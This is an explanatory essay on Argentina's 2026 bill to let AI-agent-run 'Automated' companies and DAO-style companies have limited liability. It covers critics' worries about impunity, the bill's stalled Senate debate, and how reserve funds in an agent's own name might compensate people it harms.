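Argentina may become one of the first countries to try limited liability for companies run by AI systems. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. As Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* explains, a company could operate through AI agents without employees if its name included the word "Automated". The bill would also create a type of company based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which software on a blockchain carries out the members' rules.

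Milei calls such businesses "non-human corporations" and says that they may have human shareholders but don't need any. According to PYMNTS, he argues that AI systems which use their own judgment in unpredictable conditions can't exist in business without limited liability. He compares the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a California court found that a DAO could count as an ordinary partnership, whose members have no limited liability. Milei sees that as a flaw in the law, but it gave users who had lost money in a hack a way to seek compensation from the DAO's members.

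The bill keeps more humans involved than Milei's description suggests. Stanciuc notes that even the DAO, the bill's most autonomous format, needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, but who is released once the company is properly registered. Someone the company defrauds three years later would have to rely on the company's own assets, or show that one of its human managers had acted deliberately or broken the law.

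Other parts of the bill would make Zucca's first problem worse. Marval notes that one person could be the sole member of any type of company, and that such a company could hold shares in other single-member companies. Public registries could not issue rules that restrict what the law allows, so a registrar worried about a chain of a hundred nearly empty companies probably couldn't demand more capital. Milei says companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners, which would help a court connect the companies, but the court would need a further rule to add up their liability.

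Critics have focused on who would escape responsibility. In a social media post quoted by PYMNTS, one engineer called the plan "programmed impunity". The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more worried about power, and warned that legal status would give AI systems access to financial and political institutions. La Prensa's *Senado* (2026) reported that Ricardo Nissen, a former company regulator, said in the Senate that the bill would turn companies into a trap that dishonest people could use to escape unharmed. He had earlier blocked a simpler type of company with human owners because he thought criminals would use it for money laundering, so his objection is only partly about AI.

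Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that nobody knew whether the new companies would work but that Argentina should try them. According to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026), he saw "no reason to think AI will be inherently less secure". Even if he is right, victims still need a company that can pay them when something goes wrong.

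The bill then stalled. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported that a Senate committee took it up again on 11 August. Eight days later the committee was still hearing from experts, who disagreed, and had called another session for the following week (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). Some provincial officials objected that the bill would take over powers that the constitution reserves for the provinces. During a visit to New York in late September, Milei was still promising limited liability for AI companies, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would require every company to have at least one identifiable, responsible human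 domiciled in Argentina.

### What is left for the AI to pay

Before the Argentine government filed its bill, El Cronista asked whether an AI could pay in the initial 25% of a company's capital with its own money, or whether a human would always have to supply it. A human or an ordinary company would nearly always have to supply it at the start. The owner also pays the insurance premiums, and under Zucca's rules the developer provides the capital for shared failures.

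An agent that earned money could take over some of these payments. If it had to set aside 20 a day, its fund would take 500 days to reach 10,000, and anyone it harmed in the first month could collect at most 600 from the fund. A rule that let agents build up reserves would therefore need a human guarantor until the fund was full.

Some slaves had a personal stake in the peculium because their owners let them use it to buy their freedom. An AI agent has a comparable stake only if its owner lets it spend what remains on its own goals. The victim receives the same amount whether or not the agent has such a stake.

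Leibo and colleagues would also let a court seize an agent's registration, which represents its right to do business. That would stop the agent from trading lawfully, but it would pay the victim only if somebody wanted to buy the registration. A registration that anyone can get for almost nothing has no resale value, unlike a taxi licence in a city that limits the number of taxis.

A fund in the agent's own name would be most useful when an agent keeps running after its owner dies, since its victims may have nobody else to sue. The money would have to be in place before the owner died. Banks and cloud companies could, for example, require this by refusing to serve an agent without such a fund. The fund would also have to stay locked for as long as the agent ran, or the owner's heirs could empty it.
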